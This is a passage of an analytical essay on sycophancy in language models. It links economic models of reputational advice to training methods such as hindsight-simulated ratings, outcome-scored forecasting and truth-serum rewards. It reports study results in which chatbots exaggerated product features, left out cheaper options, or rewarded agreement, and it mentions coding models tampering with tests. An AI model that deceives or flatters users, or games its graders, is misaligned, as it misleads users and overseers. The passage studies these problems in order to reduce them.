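| Collapse | Collapses | 50% |

When the boss sees what the adviser prepared for, preparing for the deal to close never makes him look worse and sometimes makes him look better, so he does it whatever his signal shows. He is right half the time, and the boss learns nothing about him. If she sees only whether he prepared correctly, she puts the chance that he is able at 60% when he is right and 40% when he is wrong. He then wants to be right, so he follows his signal and is right 62.5% of the time. The boss gets better decisions and learns more about his ability when she doesn't look at what he did.

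Hiding the action helps only when one signal reflects much better on the employee than the other. If able employees also recognised at least 75% of the deals that would collapse, he could follow his signal even with the boss watching, and she would do better to watch. She also has to keep her promise not to look. Once he has acted, she always learns more by looking, and she is most tempted to look in the cases where she should have promised not to. A developer could remove the temptation by writing a grading program that never receives the information.

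Fear of failure keeps Prat's agent honest, so the boss can safely see more of his actions if she is more likely to learn their results. She does worst when she sees the action but never the result. Prat notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a public decision only after the government has implemented it. He also cites evidence that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. That is consistent with his model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

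Preference-based training usually has the worst combination, because raters see the answer but rarely learn what came of it. Training on mathematics and programming problems comes closer to Prat's remedy, because an automatic check can score an answer only on whether it is right, however confident or agreeable it sounds. But Prat's agent can succeed only by making the right choice, while a coding model might also pass by tampering with the tests, which a grader given only the result would miss.

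## Does judging advice later, after its results are known, help?

Raters usually score a chatbot's answer as soon as they read it, so they can compare it only with what they already believe. If they were judging medical advice and waited until the treatment had worked or failed, they could compare the answer with what happened. Waiting makes it riskier for an adviser to agree with a false belief, though the adviser may still slant its reports to look competent.

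### Why readers take agreement as a sign of quality

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, ask why newspapers slant the news even when their readers want only the truth. Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper is careless. The newspaper may therefore hesitate to print the story, even if it has good evidence.

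In the model, a question has two possible answers. An excellent newspaper always learns the right one and reports it. An ordinary newspaper gets a signal that is usually right, and can report either answer. Readers don't know which kind they are reading, and the newspaper wants them to think it is excellent so they will keep buying it.

Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that a tax cut will raise employment. The paper is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary, and an ordinary paper's signals are 80% accurate. If every paper is honest, readers expect an excellent paper to report that the cut will work 70% of the time. They expect the same report from an ordinary paper 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

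P(excellent | report agrees with readers) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 53%

P(excellent | report disagrees) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44%.

The readers in this calculation, who don't enjoy agreement, think they are probably right, so they expect a paper that makes mistakes to contradict them more often. Raters who can't check an answer may mark down a correction for the same reason, even if they have no wish to be flattered or to support the user.

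Gentzkow and Shapiro point to an experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results supported their own views. A Bayesian reader would do the same, although psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence of bias.

An ordinary paper can gain 9 percentage points of reputation by agreeing with its readers, so it starts to misreport contrary signals. It can't do so every time, because then only excellent papers would ever disagree and disagreement would prove excellence. The slant stops growing when ordinary papers agree with readers exactly as often as excellent ones do. If readers' prior is θ and the accuracy of an ordinary paper's signals is π, this happens when ordinary papers misreport a fraction

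(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

of their contrary signals, which is 21% in the example. The fraction rises to 29% if readers are 75% sure, and falls to 12% if ordinary papers are 90% accurate.

### How much checking it takes

Now suppose readers sometimes learn the truth before they judge the paper. A wrong report proves that the paper is ordinary, while a right one raises the probability that it is excellent to 56%. An ordinary paper with a contrary signal thinks that the signal is right with probability 63%, so it would rather be honest if the truth comes out. If μ is the probability that it does, the gain from misreporting is

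(1 − μ) × (gain if the truth stays hidden) + μ × (gain if it comes out).

When readers expect honesty, misreporting gains 8.9 points if the truth stays hidden and loses 14.6 if it comes out. Honesty therefore pays once μ reaches about 38%. Below that, the slant shrinks steadily as μ rises:

| Chance that readers learn the truth | Contrary signals that an ordinary paper misreports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
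| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 38% or more | 0% |

These figures assume that the newspaper shares its readers' prior belief and values every point of reputation equally. Gentzkow and Shapiro also assume that this prior is weaker than the newspaper's evidence. Otherwise, even a newspaper that expected the truth to come out would predict whatever its readers already believed.

A developer may likewise not need to check every answer. Suppose raters who can't check an answer favour agreement with a false belief by an average log-odds of 0.5, while raters who know the outcome favour correction by 1.5. If a quarter of the comparisons came from the second group, the average preference for agreement would be zero. But the newspaper in the model can't tell when the truth will come out, whereas a reward model receives every question as input. If developers check only questions about elections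 and prices, the reward model may learn to reward correction on those questions and agreement on all others.

Real forecasters behave roughly as the theory predicts. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. After allowing for the betting odds, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that from 1994 to 2000 sports editors at the *New York Times* picked the Giants more often than the average football team and the Jets less often, although backing both local teams might have pleased readers. Financial analysts' forecasts also become less biased as a company's earnings announcement approaches. These examples don't isolate the effect of feedback. Weather forecasts, for example, also matter more to people's immediate plans than most political news does.

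### When other newspapers supply the check

Competitors can also reveal the truth. Suppose one newspaper breaks a story, and others then learn the facts and publish reports. The later newspapers report honestly to protect their reputations. With more independent newspapers, readers are more likely to see a correction, and with enough of them the first newspaper stops slanting its stories. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that American television news treated the two main candidates in the 2000 election more evenly where there was more competition.

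If one owner controls all the newspapers and readers judge them as a group, the later papers confirm the first report whether or not it is true, so adding papers does not reduce the slant. A language model that grades answers from a copy of itself may also confirm the copy's errors, though because the two share blind spots rather than a reputation.

The market may also split when readers disagree, with one newspaper slanting its reports to the left for readers on the left and another slanting to the right for readers on the right. But a newspaper with equal numbers of both kinds of reader reports honestly, because any slant that pleased one group would displease the other just as much. A chatbot doesn't have this incentive to be honest, because it can give each user a different answer.

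### Advice that prevents its own test

So far, we have assumed that the adviser can't affect whether anyone learns if its advice was right. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) gives the example of an analyst who advises an investor against a start-up. Unless someone funds the start-up, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded.

Suppose everyone thinks a start-up has a 40% chance of success, and investors will fund it if they think the chance is at least 25%. The analyst is equally likely to have signals that are 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss, so they are right 70% of the time on average. After a good signal, the analyst puts the chance of success at 61%. If investors expect honesty, the two recommendations lead on average to these estimates that the analyst is able:

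| Recommendation | If the outcome always comes out | If it comes out only when investors fund the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 46% | 46% |
| Don't invest | 35% | 54% |

If investors always learned the outcome, the analyst would recommend investing. But a recommendation not to invest lowers investors' estimate of the chance of success to 22%, so they keep their money and never learn whether the start-up would have succeeded. They then judge the analyst by their own belief that it would probably have failed. The analyst therefore advises against a start-up that will probably succeed. In this example, honesty is possible only if the initial chance of success is between 44% and 70%, compared with 30% to 70% when investors always learn the outcome.

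A better reputation can make this worse. If the analyst's signals were right only 65% of the time, investors would still see a 26% chance of success after a negative report. They would fund the start-up anyway and learn the result, so the analyst would do better to be honest. Camara and Dupuis use the term "guru effect" for cases where people follow a respected expert so closely that the expert can prevent the advice from being tested.

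A second analyst can help. If one is positive and the other negative, investors still think the chance is 40% and fund the start-up, so neither analyst can be sure of avoiding a test. But if a lone analyst could not stop the investment and two together could, adding the second makes honesty harder.

In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an organisation may also veto a risky recommendation. Nobody sees an outcome after safe or vetoed advice, and the model assumes that the adviser's reputation then stays the same. The adviser recommends the risky option only if its probability of success is at least

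loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus for success + loss from failure).

If an adviser loses three units of reputation for a visible failure and gains one for a success, it must be at least 75% sure of success before recommending action. A two-unit bonus for success lowers this threshold to 50%. Stricter vetting doesn't change the threshold, but it leaves fewer outcomes to learn from. Senior advisers will be more cautious than junior ones if failure hurts them more and success helps them less, though Lukyanov and Vlasova note that this pattern can reverse.

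Even helping the client can discourage advice. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) considers a project that succeeds only if the adviser's favourable assessment is correct and the client puts in enough effort. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate. If the client's effort gives a good project a 50% chance of success, a failure lowers the probability that the adviser is the more accurate kind to 44%. If effort raises that chance to 90%, a failure lowers the probability to 29%, because poor execution is a less plausible explanation. Making effort easier for the client can therefore lead an adviser who dislikes income risk to withhold a useful recommendation, whereas reducing a fixed set-up cost can't.

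A chatbot could learn similar caution without caring about its reputation. If training gives a neutral score to advice that nobody tests, recommending inaction will score better than recommending any action that loses points on average. Developers could instead estimate the missing results from similar cases in which people acted, but they would need to know which cases were really similar.

### Showing raters a simulated result

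Waiting for real results takes time, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect better ratings would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the results instead, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*). A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next. The rater sees this predicted outcome before choosing between answers.

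The researchers trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the user had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to choose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, but the user had to ask about the features. Some features were listed only as "not specified", which gave the chatbot an opportunity to exaggerate.

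For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the user and the rater, and usually simulated the outcome too. The rater was told whether the chosen option met the requirement under "partial hindsight", and was given full information under "oracle hindsight".

They scored how good each decision really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

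| What the chatbot trained on | Satisfaction straight after the conversation | True value of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings made users almost perfectly satisfied but left them much worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its resolution was not specified. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for $1,438. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered the true value of decisions, while training with hindsight raised the true value substantially.

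Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot, and then those who had bought an item learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the item.

| Chatbot trained with | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | True value | Regret rate, from returned items |
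|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. Someone who rates an answer at the end of a conversation may therefore approve of bad advice without preferring it to good advice. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a real loss.

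The benefits carried over to other tasks, although the chatbots had trained only on shopping. On the TrustLLM benchmark, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on tests of hallucination was 44% before this training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training with hindsight. On HaluEval's question-answering test, the figures were 57%, 50% and 58%. Hindsight also did better than immediate ratings on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on tests of privacy.

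Sycophancy changed much less. TrustLLM measures how often a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. They shifted 68.5% of the time before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings. The change may have been small because users in the shopping task hoped to find a suitable product but held no false beliefs for the chatbot to endorse. The task therefore trained the chatbot not to raise false hopes rather than to contradict users.

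### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

The third row of the shopping results is surprising because a chatbot's own model seems poorly suited to judging its advice. Liang and colleagues explain the result by separating the user's predictions from the simulator's. Users who rate a conversation immediately have to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by lying. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot's words can change what the user buys but not how the simulator predicts the purchase will turn out.

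Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution, and the one they are considering has a 30% chance of having it. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot claims that it has 8K, the user becomes 95% sure, buys it, and gives a high rating because they expect a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A simulator that uses the 30% figure gives an average value of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. An honest answer would have led the user to buy nothing, for a value of 0, so lying now scores lower than honesty.

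But the lie is rewarded again if the simulator wrongly gives the television a 60% chance of having 8K, because the purchase then has an average value of 0.20. Hiding the conversation from the simulator removes the reward for inflating the user's expectations, but the adviser is still rewarded for steering users towards choices that the simulator overrates, and long training may lead it to more of them.

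*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) also found this problem when a model proposed ways to improve other language models. When a fixed predictor supplied the rewards, training increasingly favoured proposals that did worse in reality, and from step 96 onwards the proposals it reinforced performed below their group's average. The paper's own method kept choosing better-than-average proposals.

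Developers should also avoid training the simulator on raters' comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model that predicted the results of a robot's pushes and misjudged the probability of a hazard by only 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never happened. A chatbot that simulates the results of its own advice should therefore do so with a separate copy that isn't trained on preferences.

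Liang and colleagues' human checks were encouraging but narrow. In all ten scenarios tested, the larger model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of participants, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. But whether a television has a feature is an easy question, and it is much harder to simulate how a patient will respond to treatment or how a friend will take an apology.

With partial hindsight, the rater learns only about the option the user bought, a limit that resembles Camara and Dupuis's result. When asked for the cheapest dishwashers with adjustable racks, one chatbot mentioned a $950 model and left out a suitable one for $770. The user chose the $950 model because it was the only one they knew met the requirement. It did have adjustable racks, so checking the purchase against the requirement wouldn't reveal the omission. Full information about every option would,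 but real buyers rarely have it.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and can be worth anything from 0 to 1, stopping after 10 steps could misjudge the difference between two answers by up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 steps by up to 0.05. Judging advice about a career or a marriage may take many steps, and a simulator's mistakes can build up over them.

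### Training on what really happened

Forecasting avoids most of these difficulties because the model's prediction usually doesn't affect the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about politics, business and the economy. They gave it only news from before a certain date, asked for the probability of a later event, and scored the forecast against what happened. They didn't have to wait for results because the events were already over. They chose events from after the model's pretraining data ended so that it couldn't remember the answers.

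When the model assigned probability p to an event, its reward was ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. If the model's estimate is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected reward of −0.61, while reporting the 70% that someone wants to hear gives −0.95. Reporting its actual estimate maximizes the model's expected reward, and a rater's opinion has no effect on the reward.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the training reduced the model's average squared error from 0.247 to 0.179. It also more than halved the gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. The trained model beat a version of Qwen3 with seven times as many weights. But no user gave an opinion in these tests, so they don't show whether the model would keep its forecast when someone disagreed.

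Developers can also collect outcomes as they happen. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks questions about coming events, stores a model's predictions and assigns rewards once the results are known. This provides a steady supply of new questions, but the reward for a question that takes two years to settle may come after developers have replaced the model.

A single result is also weak evidence about an answer's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so training on outcomes alone may reinforce shortcuts. Averaging out luck takes a lot of data, whereas a rater can compare two answers in a few minutes. If one kind of advice succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

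Advice is harder to score than a forecast because the result also depends on what the user does. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) addresses this in a simulated business by letting a model continue from the same morning in four different ways. The history and the future random events are the same each time, so any difference in the final results comes from the model's decisions. Nobody can rerun a real case, such as a patient's illness, in this way.

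Medical advice can be judged using records of what happened to other patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model proposes treatments, and a second model chooses among them using estimates based on how patients later fared. But doctors often give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, which can make those treatments look harmful in the records. Anyone who uses these records to judge advice has to correct for differences between the patients.

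### When the later result rewards agreement too

Some outcomes are easy to record but don't show whether advice was good. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They wanted to train it on changes in users' depression, but too few users complete repeated questionnaires. The company does know which users come back.

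Researchers trained a model to predict 39 aspects of users' later behaviour, and used its predictions to choose between possible replies in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only to make users more likely to return had little effect, because one reply rarely makes much difference to whether they do. Choosing replies using a mixture of 26 signals, including insight and appreciation, raised the predicted rate of return by 1.54 percentage points. Choosing only replies that users were likely to agree with achieved 95% of that gain.

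Rewarding agreement alone also made users write shorter messages. They showed fewer signs of distress, but Zhu and colleagues think they were disclosing less, not feeling better. The company therefore used the mixture to train the version it released. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, this version raised the share who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more insight and agreement, but none of these measures shows whether their health improved.

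After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The results from Ash suggest that this could still reward sycophancy if the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back.

Asking users for a later opinion may not help either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, who were assigned either a chatbot for discussing personal matters or no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined than users of a neutral one to turn to AI rather than to friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early, lasted throughout the study, and had more to do with feeling understood than with feeling certain.

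Some people change their minds about an AI's help after acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were rated thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, and some complained that the words weren't really theirs. A rating collected after the message was sent could have captured this regret, but a company usually learns of the regret only if the user comes back and mentions it.

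Questions of taste or conduct may have no result that settles them. A publisher's rejection doesn't prove that praise for a novel was excessive, and a friend's forgiveness doesn't prove that the user was in the wrong. Sycophantic advice can also prevent the most useful test. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who were told they were right became less willing to repair a relationship. Someone who never apologises won't find out whether an apology would have worked, just as the investor never learns how the start-up would have done.

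## Can accurate answers that go against expectation be rewarded directly?

An adviser may fail to report contrary evidence even when the evaluator will learn the outcome. The employee in an earlier example received a bad signal about a deal but still thought it would probably close, so he predicted that it would, and his boss never heard the evidence. She could try to draw it out by paying more for unexpected answers, but it is difficult to do this without paying people simply to disagree.

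### Paying for disagreement

In the example, everyone initially thinks the deal has an 80% chance of closing, and the employee's signals are 70% accurate. He puts the chance of collapse at 37% after a bad signal and 10% after a good one. Suppose the boss pays him 1 for correctly predicting that the deal will close and a different amount for correctly predicting that it will collapse.

| Pay for correctly predicting collapse | Prediction after a good signal | Prediction after a bad signal |
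|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close | Close |
| 4 | Close | Collapse |
| 12 | Collapse | Collapse |

Any amount between about 1.7 and 9.3 makes the employee report his signal. Paying 4 also matches the initial odds of 80 to 20, so an employee with no evidence would earn the same on average from either prediction and gain nothing by being contrary.

The boss has to know what people expect, because the right payment depends on it. If she paid 4, he would always predict collapse when the deal was equally likely to close or collapse, and never predict it when the deal was 95% likely to close. She also has to learn the outcome. If she can't, and pays him just for contradicting the general view, he will contradict it every time.

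Developers face a similar problem if they discourage agreement without checking whether the user is right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on questions that included a user's suggested answer. The reward models preferred the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they got right without a suggestion, depending on the model.

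The researchers then measured the average difference in each reward model's internal activity between answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed. They removed this difference, hoping to remove the preference for agreement too. The table averages their results over the five reward models and four sets of questions.

| What the reward model accepted | Before the edit | After the edit |
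|---|---|---|
| A wrong suggestion, on questions it would have got right | 44% | 38% |
| A correct suggestion, on questions it would have got wrong | 51% | 27% |

The edit removed much more helpful agreement than harmful agreement, but it didn't make the reward models reject everything users suggested. Fein and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on the edited scores, so their results don't show that penalising agreement produces a chatbot that disagrees with everyone.

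The same method worked well against a bias towards confident wording. Before the edit, the reward models chose the correct answer about 23 percentage points less often if it opened with an admission of uncertainty. After the edit, this difference almost disappeared. A reward model can recognise hedging from the words alone, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore penalise agreement only when the request contains a false belief.

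### Separating pressure from evidence

Another approach is to reward the model for following evidence while ignoring pressure. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, wrote two opposing passages of evidence for each question, one for a claim and one against it. They recorded the model's answer to each passage when no user gave an opinion. They then added a user who asserted the claim with increasing authority, and trained the model with a reward made up of several parts:

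- staying close to its unpressured answer to the same passage
- following the passage's evidence, with a further reward for adopting the opposing position when the passage contradicted the user
- on mathematics and physics, matching the unpressured answer again, as a stand-in for correctness
- a penalty for hedging and for agreeing with the user's claim.

The penalty applies even when the passage supports the user, so the other parts of the reward have to outweigh it in those cases. When the researchers left it out for one Llama model, a measure of hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other measures barely changed. The original model had scored only 0 to 0.07 on this measure, so the penalty seems mainly to have prevented behavior that the rest of the reward would have encouraged. The penalty could also discourage honest expressions of uncertainty, which the reward models in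 Fein and colleagues' study already scored lower.

The researchers used the same automatic language classifier for the reward and for their main measures, so the better evidence comes from an outside test. When a user suggested a wrong answer, training reduced sycophancy by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models. But the rates remained high, with the Llama model's, for example, falling from 71.5% to 55%. Training also made models less likely to validate users or avoid giving clear guidance, but it did not make them better at challenging a doubtful framing or resisting moral sycophancy.

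The reward term for factual correctness compares an answer with the one the model gave without pressure, so a model that was wrong without pressure earns a reward for staying wrong under pressure. None of the other rewards compares an answer with the truth either.

### When standing out pays too well

Rewarding only accuracy can still produce exaggerated answers if advisers compete to be the most accurate. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines this competition with concern for reputation in one model. An adviser who wants to look competent shifts a forecast towards the expected answer, while one who wants to win a contest may shift it away.

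Take the employee who has to forecast how much a deal will earn. The general expectation is $4 million, his evidence points to $10 million, and both are equally reliable, so his honest estimate is $7 million. Now suppose that a very large number of employees have equally good evidence of their own, and only the closest forecast wins a prize. His chance of winning with a forecast m is proportional to

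P(truth is m | his evidence) / density of rival forecasts at m when the truth is m.

Rivals also give some weight to the general expectation, so fewer of them will be close to the truth if it is far from that expectation. He therefore gives up a little accuracy to make a forecast with fewer rivals nearby. If everyone moves a fraction k of the way from the general expectation to their own evidence, the equilibrium in this example satisfies k² + k = 1, so k = 0.618, compared with 0.5 for an honest estimate. He forecasts $7.7 million as a result.

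A boss who understands the contest can correct for this by dividing the forecast's distance from $4 million by 0.618 and adding the result to $4 million, which recovers the $10 million. Someone who takes the forecast at face value will still be misled. The correction works here because the prize depends only on the outcome. It fails when the employee cares about his reputation, because he then changes his report in response.

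People may contradict expectations even without a contest. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers who care about their reputation contradict the prior, or other people's recommendations, too often. An earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), reaches its results without assuming competition. Some decision makers don't consult advisers at all, although the advice is free. Even advisers who care only about the outcome then slant their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to overreact against their advice.

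### Choosing between two plausible answers

A small preference for unexpected answers can still encourage honesty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who must choose between a speaker who knows the truth and one who knows nothing. Both speakers want only to be chosen. The main application is a rater comparing answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the necessary information.

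Suppose the best price for a product is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. One chatbot has access to this price, and the other has to guess. The rater has her own estimate, which is always within $5 of the best price. If only one answer is within $5 of her estimate, she knows that it came from the chatbot with access to the price. If both answers are that close, she can't tell which is right.

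If she tossed a coin in those cases, the guesser would always do best by answering $10. An answer in the middle of the range is plausible to her half the time, whereas an answer of $0 or $20 is plausible only a quarter of the time. The best equilibrium for the rater requires her to make up for this difference:

| Guess | Chance that it is plausible | Chance that she picks it if plausible | Overall chance of winning |
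|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | 42% | 21% |
| $0 or $20 | 25% | 83% | 21% |

The guesser now has no reason to prefer the middle, so it picks prices at random from the whole range. The informed chatbot reports the truth, because any other answer is more likely to look implausible. When both answers are plausible, they are equally likely to be right, so the rater does no worse by favouring the more extreme one. She picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that she couldn't do better even by committing to a different rule in advance.

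Ottaviani and Sørensen reached a more pessimistic conclusion about advisers who want to look competent because they tied an adviser's reward to the evaluator's belief about it. Two equally credible advisers must then receive the same reward. A rater who picks a winner can reward them differently, which makes this result relevant to training on comparisons.

But the preference has to be the right size. If the rater always picked the more extreme of two plausible answers, a guess of $10 would never win, and the guesser would move towards the ends of the range. A chatbot's reputation also matters. If the rater is initially 60% sure that one chatbot is the informed one, that chatbot will keep its guesses to the middle two-thirds of the range when it has to guess. Hörner and Onuchic therefore predict that trusted systems will make safer, more sycophantic errors.

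Their result shows that comparisons can produce honest answers, but not that they will, because the model has other equilibria, including one in which the answers convey nothing. Sharma and colleagues also found that actual raters slightly preferred answers that matched the user's views when other features were equal. In ordinary training, the same chatbot often writes both answers, so there may be no informed speaker for raters to identify.

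### Paying an adviser who turns out to be wrong

An adviser may also avoid unusual recommendations for fear of being wrong. In an example from the previous section, an adviser who lost three units of reputation for a visible failure and gained one for a success needed to be 75% sure before recommending a risky project. A two-unit bonus for success lowered this threshold to 50%. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that paying the adviser after a failure can lower the threshold by the same amount more cheaply.

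If the reputational gains and losses stay the same, paying two units after a failure also lowers the threshold to 50%. Suppose advisers' confidence in their projects is spread evenly between 20% and 80%. Those above the threshold are 65% sure on average, so the success bonus costs an average of 1.3 units per recommendation and the failure payment only 0.7. The failure payment also goes more often to hesitant advisers, whose decisions the organisation wants to change, whereas the success bonus goes more often to the most confident, who need the least encouragement.

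In general, if an adviser at the target confidence c expects to lose D by recommending the project, the cheapest contract pays

D / (1 − c)

after a failure and nothing extra after a success. In the example, D is 1 and c is 0.5. The result doesn't require advisers to dislike risk. The payment also needn't be cash, since an organisation could promise not to reduce an adviser's responsibilities because an approved project failed.

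Lukyanov and colleagues also prove that the organisation should never remove all of the excess caution. At the ideal threshold, the least promising project is barely worth doing, so the organisation loses almost nothing by giving up a few such projects and saves substantially on payments. This assumes that the organisation can commit to carrying out risky advice and that the payments come on top of a fixed salary. If it could adjust the salary freely, the two kinds of payment might cost the same overall.

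The cost advantage doesn't carry over to training a chatbot, because a higher reward costs the developer no money. Rewarding failure might even do harm. In the example, it leaves a gap of two units between the rewards for right and wrong answers, compared with six under the success bonus. The smaller gap doesn't matter in the economic model, which has no hidden effort, but it would give a chatbot a weaker incentive to learn which recommendations succeed. The more useful lesson for developers is that a heavy penalty for wrong answers can discourage good but unusual ones.

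### Scoring surprise when nobody knows the truth

The payment of 4 for correctly predicting collapse requires the boss to know what happened. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, is a form of peer prediction: it scores people's answers against one another's when nobody can check them. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method then rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted:

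answer score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose 60% of people answer "true" when everyone predicted 75%. Each person who said "true" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, and each who said "false" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. "False" scores higher because more people chose it than expected, even though it is still the minority answer.

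Respondents also lose points for inaccurate predictions. In the usual version, the loss is the KL divergence between the actual shares and the prediction, which is 0.05 for everyone in this example. All the scores then add up to zero.

The method relies on people's own opinions being evidence about what others think. Suppose it is equally likely that 40% or 20% of a large population believes "false". Someone who believes "false" has reason to think the higher figure is more likely, and will predict that 33% of people believe it. Someone who believes "true" will predict that 29% of people believe "false". The average prediction lies between the two, so each person expects their own answer to be more common than the average prediction suggests.

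If everyone else is honest, a person who believes "false" expects an answer score of 0.05 for saying so and −0.06 for saying "true". A person who believes "true" expects 0.01 for saying so and −0.10 for saying "false". So both expect a higher score for stating what they believe, even though nobody checks whether they are right.

This method rewards honesty rather than truth. If 10% of people believe a false conspiracy theory and everyone predicted that only 2% would, each believer scores ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61.

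### Training a model on surprise

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used this score to train SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, without using correct answers or human preferences. They gave the model true-or-false questions together with a user's opinion. It responded to each question 64 times, each time giving an answer and a predicted percentage. They scored the responses as if they came from 64 different people, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

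The theory treats each response as coming from a respondent with a private signal, drawn from the model's own uncertain belief. It assumes that one response provides evidence about how others will answer, and that sycophancy affects only the answer, by making a response repeat the user's view with some fixed probability, whatever its signal.

Under these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove three results. A response maximises its reward by predicting the group's answers as accurately as it can. In a large enough group, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, even if many others are sycophantic. Finally, the group can't raise its average answer score by adopting another shared rule. For example, if every response agrees with the user and predicts that the others will too, they all score zero.

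The proofs leave some gaps. A group that always reported the opposite of its belief would score as well as an honest one, so training depends on the model starting out mostly honest. A group that unanimously agrees with the user gives the algorithm nothing to learn from, because all the rewards are equal. And the proofs show only that honest answers have the higher expected reward, not that training will reduce sycophancy.

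That higher reward also depends on accurate predictions. Suppose 70% of the responses repeat a user's false claim, but all 64 included a prediction that only 50% would. The sycophantic responses score ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34 and the honest ones score ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51, so training would make sycophancy more common. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise temporarily while the predictions improved, and saw this in four of the five training runs that used some version of the score.

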